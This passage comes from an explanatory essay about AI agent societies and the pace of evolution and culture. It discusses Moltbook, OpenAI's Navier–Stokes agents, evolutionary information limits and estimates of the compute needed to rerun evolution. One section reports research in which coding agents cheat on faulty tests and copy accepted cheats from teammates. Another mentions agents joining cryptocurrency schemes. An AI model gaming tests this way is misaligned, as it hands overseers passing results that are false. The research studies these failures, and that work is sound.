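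More than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praising the question as interesting, and only 4 of 111 contained correct reasoning. To test whether the discussion contained useful hints, the researchers removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

Two easier tasks help to show what went wrong. In the first, a post contained a school-level arithmetic question, and the facts needed to answer it were in separate comments. For example, to find a basketball player's total points over four years, an agent had to learn from the comments that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points in each, then calculate 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. In the second, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

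| Task | Posts | Posts that drew a reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 17 replies were right, 1 was wrong and 5 did not try |
| Counting | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 of 17 replies continued the count correctly |

In the arithmetic task, the agents could combine information from several others but rarely did. Counting is easier, yet the replies to the counting task were worse, and ten of the 17 were off-topic or spam.

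Low participation only partly explains Moltbook's results on the expert questions. If every question had drawn a discussion as good as those on the 35, Moltbook would have answered about 185 correctly, compared with about 151 for GPT-5.2 and 339 for Claude. That estimate is probably too high, because GPT-5.2 did twice as well on those 35 questions as on the whole set, which suggests they were easier. More participation would have closed most of the gap, but it would not have made the group better than its best member.

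### Agents that talk without changing

An earlier study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), examined whether Moltbook's agents influenced each other, using activity from the site's launch in late January to 8 February. In those 12 days, 81% of posts drew at least one comment, compared with 1.6% of the expert questions in April. Agents may have been less likely to comment on exam questions, or activity may have fallen by April, but neither study establishes the cause.

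The high comment rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a small fraction of accounts produced it. Of more than two million accounts, only 38,830 had posted and 18,285 had commented. Ten accounts wrote over 40% of the 1.8 million comments.

The researchers used software that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers to measure how similar two posts were. To test whether agents influenced each other, they compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. On average, the commenting agent's posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a post chosen at random from the same day. Votes had no measurable effect either. An agent's next ten posts were no more similar to its popular posts than to its unpopular ones.

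The most active agents changed least, and no lasting leaders emerged. The researchers posted 45 requests for influential users or notable posts, and only one drew recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. Yet the agents could act together quickly when there was something to gain. Without prompting from the researchers, they wrote thousands of posts taking part in schemes to mint joke cryptocurrencies.

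The study covered only twelve days and did not apply the same measures to a new human forum. People who join a gardening forum may also keep writing about their own gardens for the first two weeks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a culture forms simply because many agents are in contact. Culture depends on agents learning from one another, and the study found little sign of that on Moltbook.

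### Ten thousand agents with one problem

An organised group of roughly 10,000 AI agents did far better in September 2026. They worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and a version that a computer could check took another 17.

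The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. Later they used a coding tool to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

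OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes effort. Moltbook's agents wrote a similar number of posts and comments, about 2.1 million, in their first 12 days. But the OpenAI agents had a shared problem, a much stronger model, and people who decided which ideas should be shared among them. They also spent most of their effort on their own work. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 per message.

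Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. How much they relied on other people's work is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent months on a related proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster's use of its products helped improve its models.

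The proof shows that an organised group of agents can solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent, so we can't tell whether the group did better than its best member would have done alone. The group surely saved time, because one agent would have taken far longer to produce the same 130 billion tokens in sequence. Only a trial of a single agent with a large budget would begin to show whether 10,000 agents could find something that one of them never would.

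Some of what a group provides may already exist inside one model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a January 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, is the source of the "societies of thought" that Evans and colleagues use to argue for a plural intelligence explosion. The inequality is hard to apply to these internal debates because nobody can test each voice alone. But a model that reasons at length already gets some of the benefit of a debate, which makes the best single member of a group harder to beat.

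### Cheating that spreads

Influence between agents can also make a group worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they would pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

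When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, which software marked as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

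Both the acceptance label and the code itself affected whether agents cheated. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission, while agents can also learn a working method from the record, and both seem to be involved.

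Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network and left the code unlabelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted. In one team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about a cheat with that label, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

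These figures come mostly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from one kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. So cheating does not spread in every AI society, and the choice of model may matter as much as the structure of the group.

Unlike Moltbook's agents, which ignored each other, Vaid's agents influenced each other, probably because they were all stuck on the same problem and a teammate's code offered a way past it. A Moltbook agent had little use for what its neighbours wrote. The influence among Vaid's agents was short-lived. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every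 agent followed the rule on the second problem.

### What a longer run might change

All of these observations were brief. The human groups in Woolley's first study met for up to five hours, the Navier–Stokes agents worked for less than four days, and the February study of Moltbook covered 12 days. Someone who watched a band of hunter-gatherers for 12 days 50,000 years ago would have seen no sign that their descendants would build observatories. If a society produces nothing in two weeks, that is weak evidence about what it would do in a thousand years.

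More time helps only if the society keeps what it learns. If each generation of agents adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it has, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) units. If half is passed on, the total never exceeds two units, however long the society runs. If 99% is passed on, it can reach 100, and it grows without limit only if nothing is lost. Real knowledge is not so uniform, but the calculation shows why a short experiment on retention can be more informative than a long one that records only activity.

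On this measure the unorganised systems look weak. Moltbook's agents barely changed in response to each other, and in Vaid's handover experiment an effect of 38 percentage points shrank to 7. Losing a habit of cheating is welcome, but a useful discovery might be lost in the same way. The Navier–Stokes team did retain a discovery, since thousands of agents built on a solution that about 100 had found. But OpenAI's staff chose that solution, passed it on, and moved the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through, so some of the improvement came from outside the society.

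The agents in these systems also did not reproduce and compete to survive, unlike those in experiments that change populations by selection. A better test of cultural progress would keep the underlying model fixed, replace the agents regularly, and let newcomers learn only from what earlier agents had left behind. If later agents could solve problems that the first ones could not, and nobody outside the society had chosen what to pass on, the progress would have come from the society itself.

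## How fast biological and cultural evolution work

Human history is the longest available test of what happens when each generation dies and the next keeps part of what it knew. But culture needed brains that could learn it and pass it on, and those brains came from genetic evolution, which is far slower. How much time a computer simulation could save depends on why the original process took so long.

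### A quarter of a million generations

The lines leading to humans and to chimpanzees separated 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025). Generation time is the average age at which parents have their young. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* uses 25 years, about the median for great apes and humans, whose generation times range from 19 to 29 years. At 25 years per generation, the split happened 220,000 to 252,000 generations ago.

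Researchers can only estimate the generation times of extinct apes, however. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* notes that researchers often assume 15 to 20 years for the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, while one reconstruction from living species gives 26.3 years. Across this range, the count is about 210,000 to 420,000 generations.

The most noticeable change in that time was in brain size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average braincase volumes, which are close to brain volumes.

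| Species | Average volume (ml) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, for comparison | 405 |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (one skull) | 360–370 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 |
| Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,499 |
| People today | 1,330 |

The *Sahelanthropus* skull is about seven million years old. This is earlier than Yoo and colleagues' date for the split, so either one of the dates is wrong or the skull did not belong to the human line. From that skull to early *Homo sapiens*, brain volume grew about fourfold, an average of some 4 cubic millimetres per generation, or roughly the size of a sesame seed.

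The average includes a long period of little growth. Among the 193 fossils in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, brain volume stayed below or just above 500 ml until about two million years ago. Most of the growth therefore happened in the last 80,000 generations, and it didn't happen in every lineage. Tattersall and colleagues mention two small-bodied species with brains of 426 and 512 ml that were alive about 100,000 and 300,000 years ago, so a lineage could evidently survive for a very long time without a large brain.

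Researchers disagree about how and why brains grew. Tattersall and colleagues call the growth episodic and irregular. They argue that because brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, the cause must have acted across many periods and environments, and they doubt that it was social life within the human family. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, instead found from 285 fossil skulls that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later ones. They separated change within species from differences between species, allowed for body size, and ran the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible family trees, dates and body weights.

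Püschel and colleagues consider this consistent with a feedback loop in which larger brains supported richer social life, culture, technology or language, which in turn favoured larger brains. If they are right, human society helped produce human intelligence as well as benefiting from it. But an accelerating curve is indirect evidence, because other causes could also produce it.

### What steady selection could have done

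Plant and animal breeders have a simple formula for how fast selection changes a trait:

response = heritability × selection differential

Heritability, in this formula, is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. The selection differential is how far the parents' average is above the population's average. Suppose heritability is 0.5 and parents are, on average, 0.1 standard deviations above the population. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, about 7 cm for men's height.) The next generation's average will then be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 standard deviations higher, or about 3.5 mm for men's height. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation takes 20 generations, or about 500 years.

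This is slow compared with a human life but very fast compared with the change seen in the fossil record. Among people now, the standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average. If that was also true in the past, the fourfold growth in brain volume amounts to about 14 standard deviations on a proportional scale. Steady selection at 0.05 standard deviations per generation would have produced it in 280 generations, or 7,000 years. The real growth took about 280,000 generations, a thousand times as long.

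The formula doesn't hold that far in practice, because a population would use up its existing genetic variation and have to wait for new mutations. A more important reason for the slow pace is probably that nothing selected for larger brains alone. Tattersall and colleagues point out that an animal lives or dies as a whole, and that one gene usually affects many traits, so a change that improves the brain may damage something else. Climates also changed erratically. Much of the time, natural selection removes the extremes from a population, which keeps its average traits about the same. A dog breeder who selects for one trait in every litter avoids most of these delays, and so does a programmer who scores candidates on one task.

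### Sixteen offspring, two survivors and three bits

The breeder's formula predicts how one trait changes, but a brain has a huge number of traits that have to fit together. Several theorists have tried to find a limit on how fast selection can specify all of them. They measure progress in bits, where one bit is enough information to rule out half of the possibilities.

Suppose each pair of parents has 16 offspring and the population stays constant. Only two offspring in each family can survive and breed, on average, so selection keeps one in eight:

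log₂(16/2) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

It takes three halvings to get from sixteen offspring to two. Three is a maximum, because some offspring die of bad luck, and those deaths give no information about which genes are better.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a general version of this limit, first published in 1995. If pairs have *N* offspring on average, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour cannot grow in the long run by more than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. That is typically a few bits for the whole animal, so any one part, such as the brain, gains only a fraction of a bit. By Worden's measure, a species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half brown gains one bit when all of them have blue eyes. A species whose members weigh 50 ± 10 kg gains one bit when the spread narrows to ± 5 kg.

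The limit restricts how much information evolution could have put into the brain's design. Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains appeared. If the brain received a tenth of a bit in each, its design contains at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain did most of its growing in two million years, which is 80,000 generations of 25 years. (Worden puts it at 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long.) A tenth of a bit per generation would then have added 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and mostly have more of the same circuits.

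Worden uses the same reasoning against the idea that the key ability behind grammar arose in a single event within the last 200,000 years. If that ability needed 24 bits of new design, the chance of getting them all at once in a population of about 2¹³ people is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 2,000. Worden rejects the idea on these grounds. But if each generation brought a fresh set of chances, the event would be quite likely over the 8,000 generations in 200,000 years. The argument is much stronger against an ability that needed 50 bits.

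### A simulation that disagreed

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) made the speed limit widely known among people interested in AI. Yudkowsky repeated the calculation for 16 offspring, estimated the limit for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, and then tried to work out how much useful information a genome could hold.

The calculation relied on an old principle, "one mutation, one death". Copying errors introduce harmful mutations, and in the long run selection has to remove them as fast as they arrive. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears at once. One that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death, so mild and severe mutations each cause about one death. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky reasoned that 1 bit of selection could therefore protect about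 100 million meaningful bases. Each base holds 2 bits, so everything that specifies a human would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a short program to check this calculation, and the results did not match it. In the simulation, each pair had four children, genes mixed at random, and the fitter half of the population survived. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, all three billion bases of the human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay withdrawing the calculation, but he still thought that species gain only about one bit per generation, because nobody sees them gain thousands of bits.

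Yudkowsky later explained the error in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. A mutation may cause a death, but that death can remove many other mutations as well. Suppose animals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average. When sex shuffles the genes, some offspring receive about 100 more than average and some about 100 fewer, because the spread is roughly the square root of the average. If the animals with the most mutations die first, each death removes about 100 more mutations than an average animal carries. The population can then tolerate about 100 new mutations per animal each generation.

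### The dispute between Worden and MacKay

The physicist David MacKay had found the same square root in 1999, in a model of how populations gain information. Each animal in the model has a genome of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and the less fit half dies. When mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation, much as Worden would expect. When parents also mix their genes, it gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

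The breeder's formula helps explain why. If a genome has 10,000 bits set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so killing the worse half raises the average by about 40 good bits in one generation. Without sex, these gains soon stop, because the descendants of the best animal take over and the animals become nearly identical. Sex combines good bits from different parents and restores the variation, so selection can raise the average again.

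The difference is very large for a real genome. If *G* is 100 million bits, √*G* is 10,000 bits per generation, so a population could set nearly its whole genome correctly in roughly 10,000 generations.

Worden replied to MacKay in 2022, objecting that MacKay measured good bits in the genome, when what matters is information expressed in the body. Worden's main objection was that MacKay's assumption that different genes' effects on fitness add up is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. Cells get energy through a cycle of chemical reactions, each of which needs its own enzyme. If one enzyme fails, the others are useless, so their effects multiply rather than add. The parts of eyes and brains depend on each other in the same way, on a larger scale.

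Worden uses a hypothetical new sense organ to illustrate how slow evolution is. The organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. No animal would get all 40 bits by chance, so the organ has to evolve in, say, ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At each stage, about one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits at random. With a 2% advantage, this variant needs about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, and 40 bits over 1,300 generations is about 0.03 bits per generation. The organ would therefore take about 32,000 years to evolve, not counting the wait for useful mutations.

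In this example, the stages happen one after another. If each of the ten parts were useful on its own, a sexually reproducing population could spread all of them at the same time. It would then gain 40 bits in 130 generations, or 0.3 bits per generation, which is ten times as fast. The rate therefore depends heavily on how often one improvement is useful only after another has spread.

Worden's objection about multiplication is also weaker than it looks. If two enzymes each become 1% more efficient, multiplying their effects gives a gain of 2.01% and adding them gives 2%, so MacKay's assumption is nearly right for small improvements to parts that already work. The objection applies best to parts that are useless until other parts exist. A new organ probably needs both kinds of change.

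### A proven but generous upper limit

A month before Worden's reply, a more general result appeared. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by comparing where a population is likely to end up under selection with where it would drift without it. If selection makes no difference to the likely outcomes, it has supplied no information. They prove that the information gained in one generation cannot exceed

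*k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population (in Worden's formula, it is the number of offspring), and *k* is 1 for species whose members have one parent and 2 for species whose members have two. *C* measures how much fitness varies among individuals. If half of them can expect 20% more offspring than average and the other half 20% fewer, *C* is about 0.03 bits.

Population size matters because each offspring's parents are a new draw from the population, and selection can bias each draw slightly. How much these draws add up to depends on how strong selection is at each gene. If only animals with one particular gene can breed, the gene takes over in a single generation, but most of the draws are wasted because they all carry the same information. Far less is wasted if selection instead slightly changes the odds at thousands of genes. This is why earlier theorists, who worked with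 populations in which chance played no part, arrived at much lower limits.

In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues followed 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which raised fitness by 1%. The effects multiplied, as Worden would want. Selection barely changed the odds at any single gene, but together the genes held 88 bits of information about the trait, with very little loss of fitness. This shows that a well-specified trait need not depend on strong selection at any gene, although it concerns how much information a population can maintain rather than how fast it can gain it.

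| Source of the limit | Conditions | Most that a species could gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Worden | Information expressed in the body | log₂(offspring per pair ÷ 2), usually a few bits |
| MacKay | Fitness adds up, no mixing of genes | About 1 bit |
| MacKay | Fitness adds up, genes mix | On the order of √*G*, or 10,000 bits if *G* is 100 million |
| Hledík and colleagues | General upper bound | *kNC*, or 600 bits if *k* = 2, *N* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.03 |

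At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was surely strong and wasteful, and some reversed earlier gains. Over the roughly 235,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, their bound allows about 18 megabytes of new information. A rate of 1 bit per generation allows about 30 kilobytes, roughly a 5,000-word essay.

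Worden's limit therefore no longer seems to apply to every species. It could still be a fair estimate for complicated organs, since the new bound is only a maximum and nobody has measured how close real species come to it. The number of bits is also a poor guide to how important a change is, because a single bit might give an animal a slightly longer toe or make its brain keep growing for another year.

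### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA lets geneticists observe selection in humans more directly, by comparing the genes of people who lived at different times. In the largest such study, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Akbari, Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years, along with 6,510 living people. They identified 347 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted.

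Some of the changes were quick by evolutionary standards. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose from about 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years, or 160 generations, presumably because it had some benefit that outweighed the disease. If one in a thousand copies of the gene had the risk variant at the start, carrying it must have raised fitness by about 3.5% per generation. Genetic scores that predict body fat fell by about one standard deviation in ten thousand years, or about 0.0025 standard deviations per generation. This is a twentieth of the speed in the breeder's example but around 50 times the average speed of brain growth.

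Scores that predict years of schooling and intelligence test results also rose. Akbari and colleagues caution that researchers measured these traits in modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what selection favoured in people who had no schools. In any case, these shifts are too small to explain how people went from stone tools to spacecraft in the same period.

The frequency of one genetic variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from about 2% to 9% between 5,500 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3%. Comparing only the beginning and the end would show a change of about one percentage point. Measurements over long intervals miss reversals like this, which is partly why evolution looks so slow in the fossil record.

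### Measuring the speed of culture

The same problem affects comparisons between culture and biology. Archaeologists can often date pots to within a few decades, while fossils may be hundreds of thousands of years apart. If jars get wider and then narrower again as fashions change, they appear to change quickly when measured over 20 years and hardly at all over 2,000. Culture could seem to evolve faster simply because people measure it over shorter periods.

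Charles Perreault tested this in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), which compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in the bodies of animals. Cultural rates fell as the measurement interval grew, just as biological ones do. But culture still changed faster after Perreault corrected for the interval, and also after he allowed for each species' generation length. Culture lets humans adapt over periods normally available only to short-lived animals, while still living long lives.

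This comparison covers changes in the size and shape of objects and bodies, not in how useful they are. A pot's shape can change every decade without the pot holding water any better. Still, the reason for the difference in speed is fairly clear, because a technique, unlike a gene, can spread without anyone having children.

AI systems are changing faster still. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in November 2026 that their time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. A 25-year human generation is about 83 times as long as that doubling time. This comparison shows how different the timescales are, but it can't be used to forecast 83 doublings because METR measured the trend over a few years and mostly on software tasks.

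### Did culture cause the human take-off?

Human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very quickly, while genes changed little. Some AI researchers fear that AI will take a similar "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human history is no reason to expect one.

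Pope argues that when other animals die, nearly everything they learned disappears, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning began to accumulate. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

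That figure is only illustrative. It rests on the assumption that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, and the share of learning that survives is a guess. Most people in a village also learn the same things, so adding up their learning would count much of it many times. But Pope's main point doesn't depend on the exact number, because learning within a life is so much faster than selection that keeping even a little of it would make a large difference.

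The fossil record fits this fairly well. Tattersall and colleagues note that brains have shrunk by 11% within our own species, from an average of 1,499 ml in its early members to 1,330 ml today. Human abilities grew most in a period when brains were not growing. Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the invention of language, in brains already capable of it, brought about the modern way of thinking.

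Critics reply that other animals were not as wasteful as Pope suggests. Young monkeys watch their parents, and some neurons in a monkey's brain respond the same way whether it performs an action or sees another animal perform it. If a way of passing on learning already existed and would have been so valuable, it is odd that selection did not expand it much earlier. Perhaps there was finally something worth passing on, such as fire or symbols, or ideas themselves began to spread, compete and evolve. A reader of Pope's essay also objected that abilities jumped a second time once enough modern humans were living together. Passing knowledge from parent to child does not explain that jump unless the size of the group matters too.

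Pope's conclusion about AI depends on whether developers are wasting learning as evolution did. He thinks they aren't, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones. He says progress might still speed up if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump that people could study as it happened.

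*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that these two mechanisms closely resemble culture. An AI system that improves the training of the next one is like a person who finds a better way to teach children. The reply adds that if human abilities had grown smoothly over millions of years, people would rightly take that as evidence that AI would develop smoothly too, so the actual history must also be some evidence about AI. This is logically correct, but a single case whose cause is only partly understood may be weak evidence.

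Part of this argument has since been put into practice, as models now help to train their successors in the loop that Genewein and colleagues describe. How abrupt the effect will be depends on how much useful learning the earlier systems lost. Pope argues that they lost far less than the billions of adjustments that died with every generation of animals, but nobody has measured the loss in those systems.

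## How much computation it would take to rerun evolution

Evolution preserved almost nothing that animals learned, but it acted on an enormous number of them. About ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any moment, and each tests a slightly different set of genes. A computer that reran evolution would have to perform the computation equivalent to all those lives or find a way to skip it. Estimates of the computation required run from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Most come from a debate about whether engineers should expect to build human-level AI because evolution produced human minds.

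### The evolutionary argument for AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people built aircraft, and Moravec thought intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence that intelligent machines are possible. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. He concluded that they probably can.

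Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this leaves the method open. It could mean that intelligence can't be a very hard problem if a blind process solved it, so engineers should find a solution of their own. Or it could mean that engineers will be able to run evolutionary search on computers fast enough to get what evolution got. They separate the two versions:

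| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| Premise 2 | If so, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution | The same |
| Premise 3 | If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers | Computers will soon be fast enough to match evolution's search within a human timescale |
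| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long | None needed |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long | Evolutionary search will produce human-level AI before long |

The first version avoids any estimate of computing power, but its third premise needs evidence from outside biology about how good programmers are. Anyone who is confident enough in programmers doesn't need the argument, because sufficiently clever programmers could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives nuclear fission and supersonic flight as examples that are harder for evolution than for people. Evolution has huge populations and much more time than people do, but it only explores small changes to what already exists, whereas people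 have theories and can plan. Shulman therefore treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty, but accepts that the advantage of planning varies from problem to problem.

The third premise of the other version is about computers, so it can be checked with arithmetic.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin by leaving out most of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy, however much selection it took to produce. They need to rerun only the part that shaped nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

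The two writers count neurons instead of animals because the computation needed to evaluate fitness depends mostly on how much brain there is to simulate. If all 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This figure is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Adding another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether, or less than a ten-millionth of all neurons.

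To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹

The computation needed per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The last column shows the total computation, which is the speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

| How the program models a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
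|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a group, with no individual detail | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| As a very simple unit | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| With realistic behaviour in each of its parts | About 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. They may have applied the reduction for the least detailed models twice, although they don't show the calculation.

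The correction strengthens their conclusion. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, a machine with 10³¹ FLOPS was a century away, one with 10³⁴ about 120 years and one with 10⁴⁴ almost 190. Running the program for longer than a year would lower the speed needed but not the total computation. The total also doesn't show how much of the work could run in parallel, which is limited because each generation can only be simulated after its parents.

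### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, or "anchors". The largest is the evolution anchor, which estimates the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Many readers have used it as an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI.

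Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and Cotra assumed that each performs 10,000 FLOPS:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP

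Cotra's total is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly because two differences happen to cancel out. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total, about thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's animals. But Cotra allows about 33 FLOPS per neuron, while the least detailed model in the table uses one. If the neurons were simulated with realistic electrical behaviour, Cotra's total would be tens of thousands of times larger.

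### The price of a world to live in

Sempere objects that neurons only do something useful when they have something to respond to. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the player, and a rerun of evolution would similarly have to simulate the animals' world. Sempere doesn't know how detailed that world has to be, and suggests it might be anything from the video game Minecraft to a whole planet with an atmosphere.

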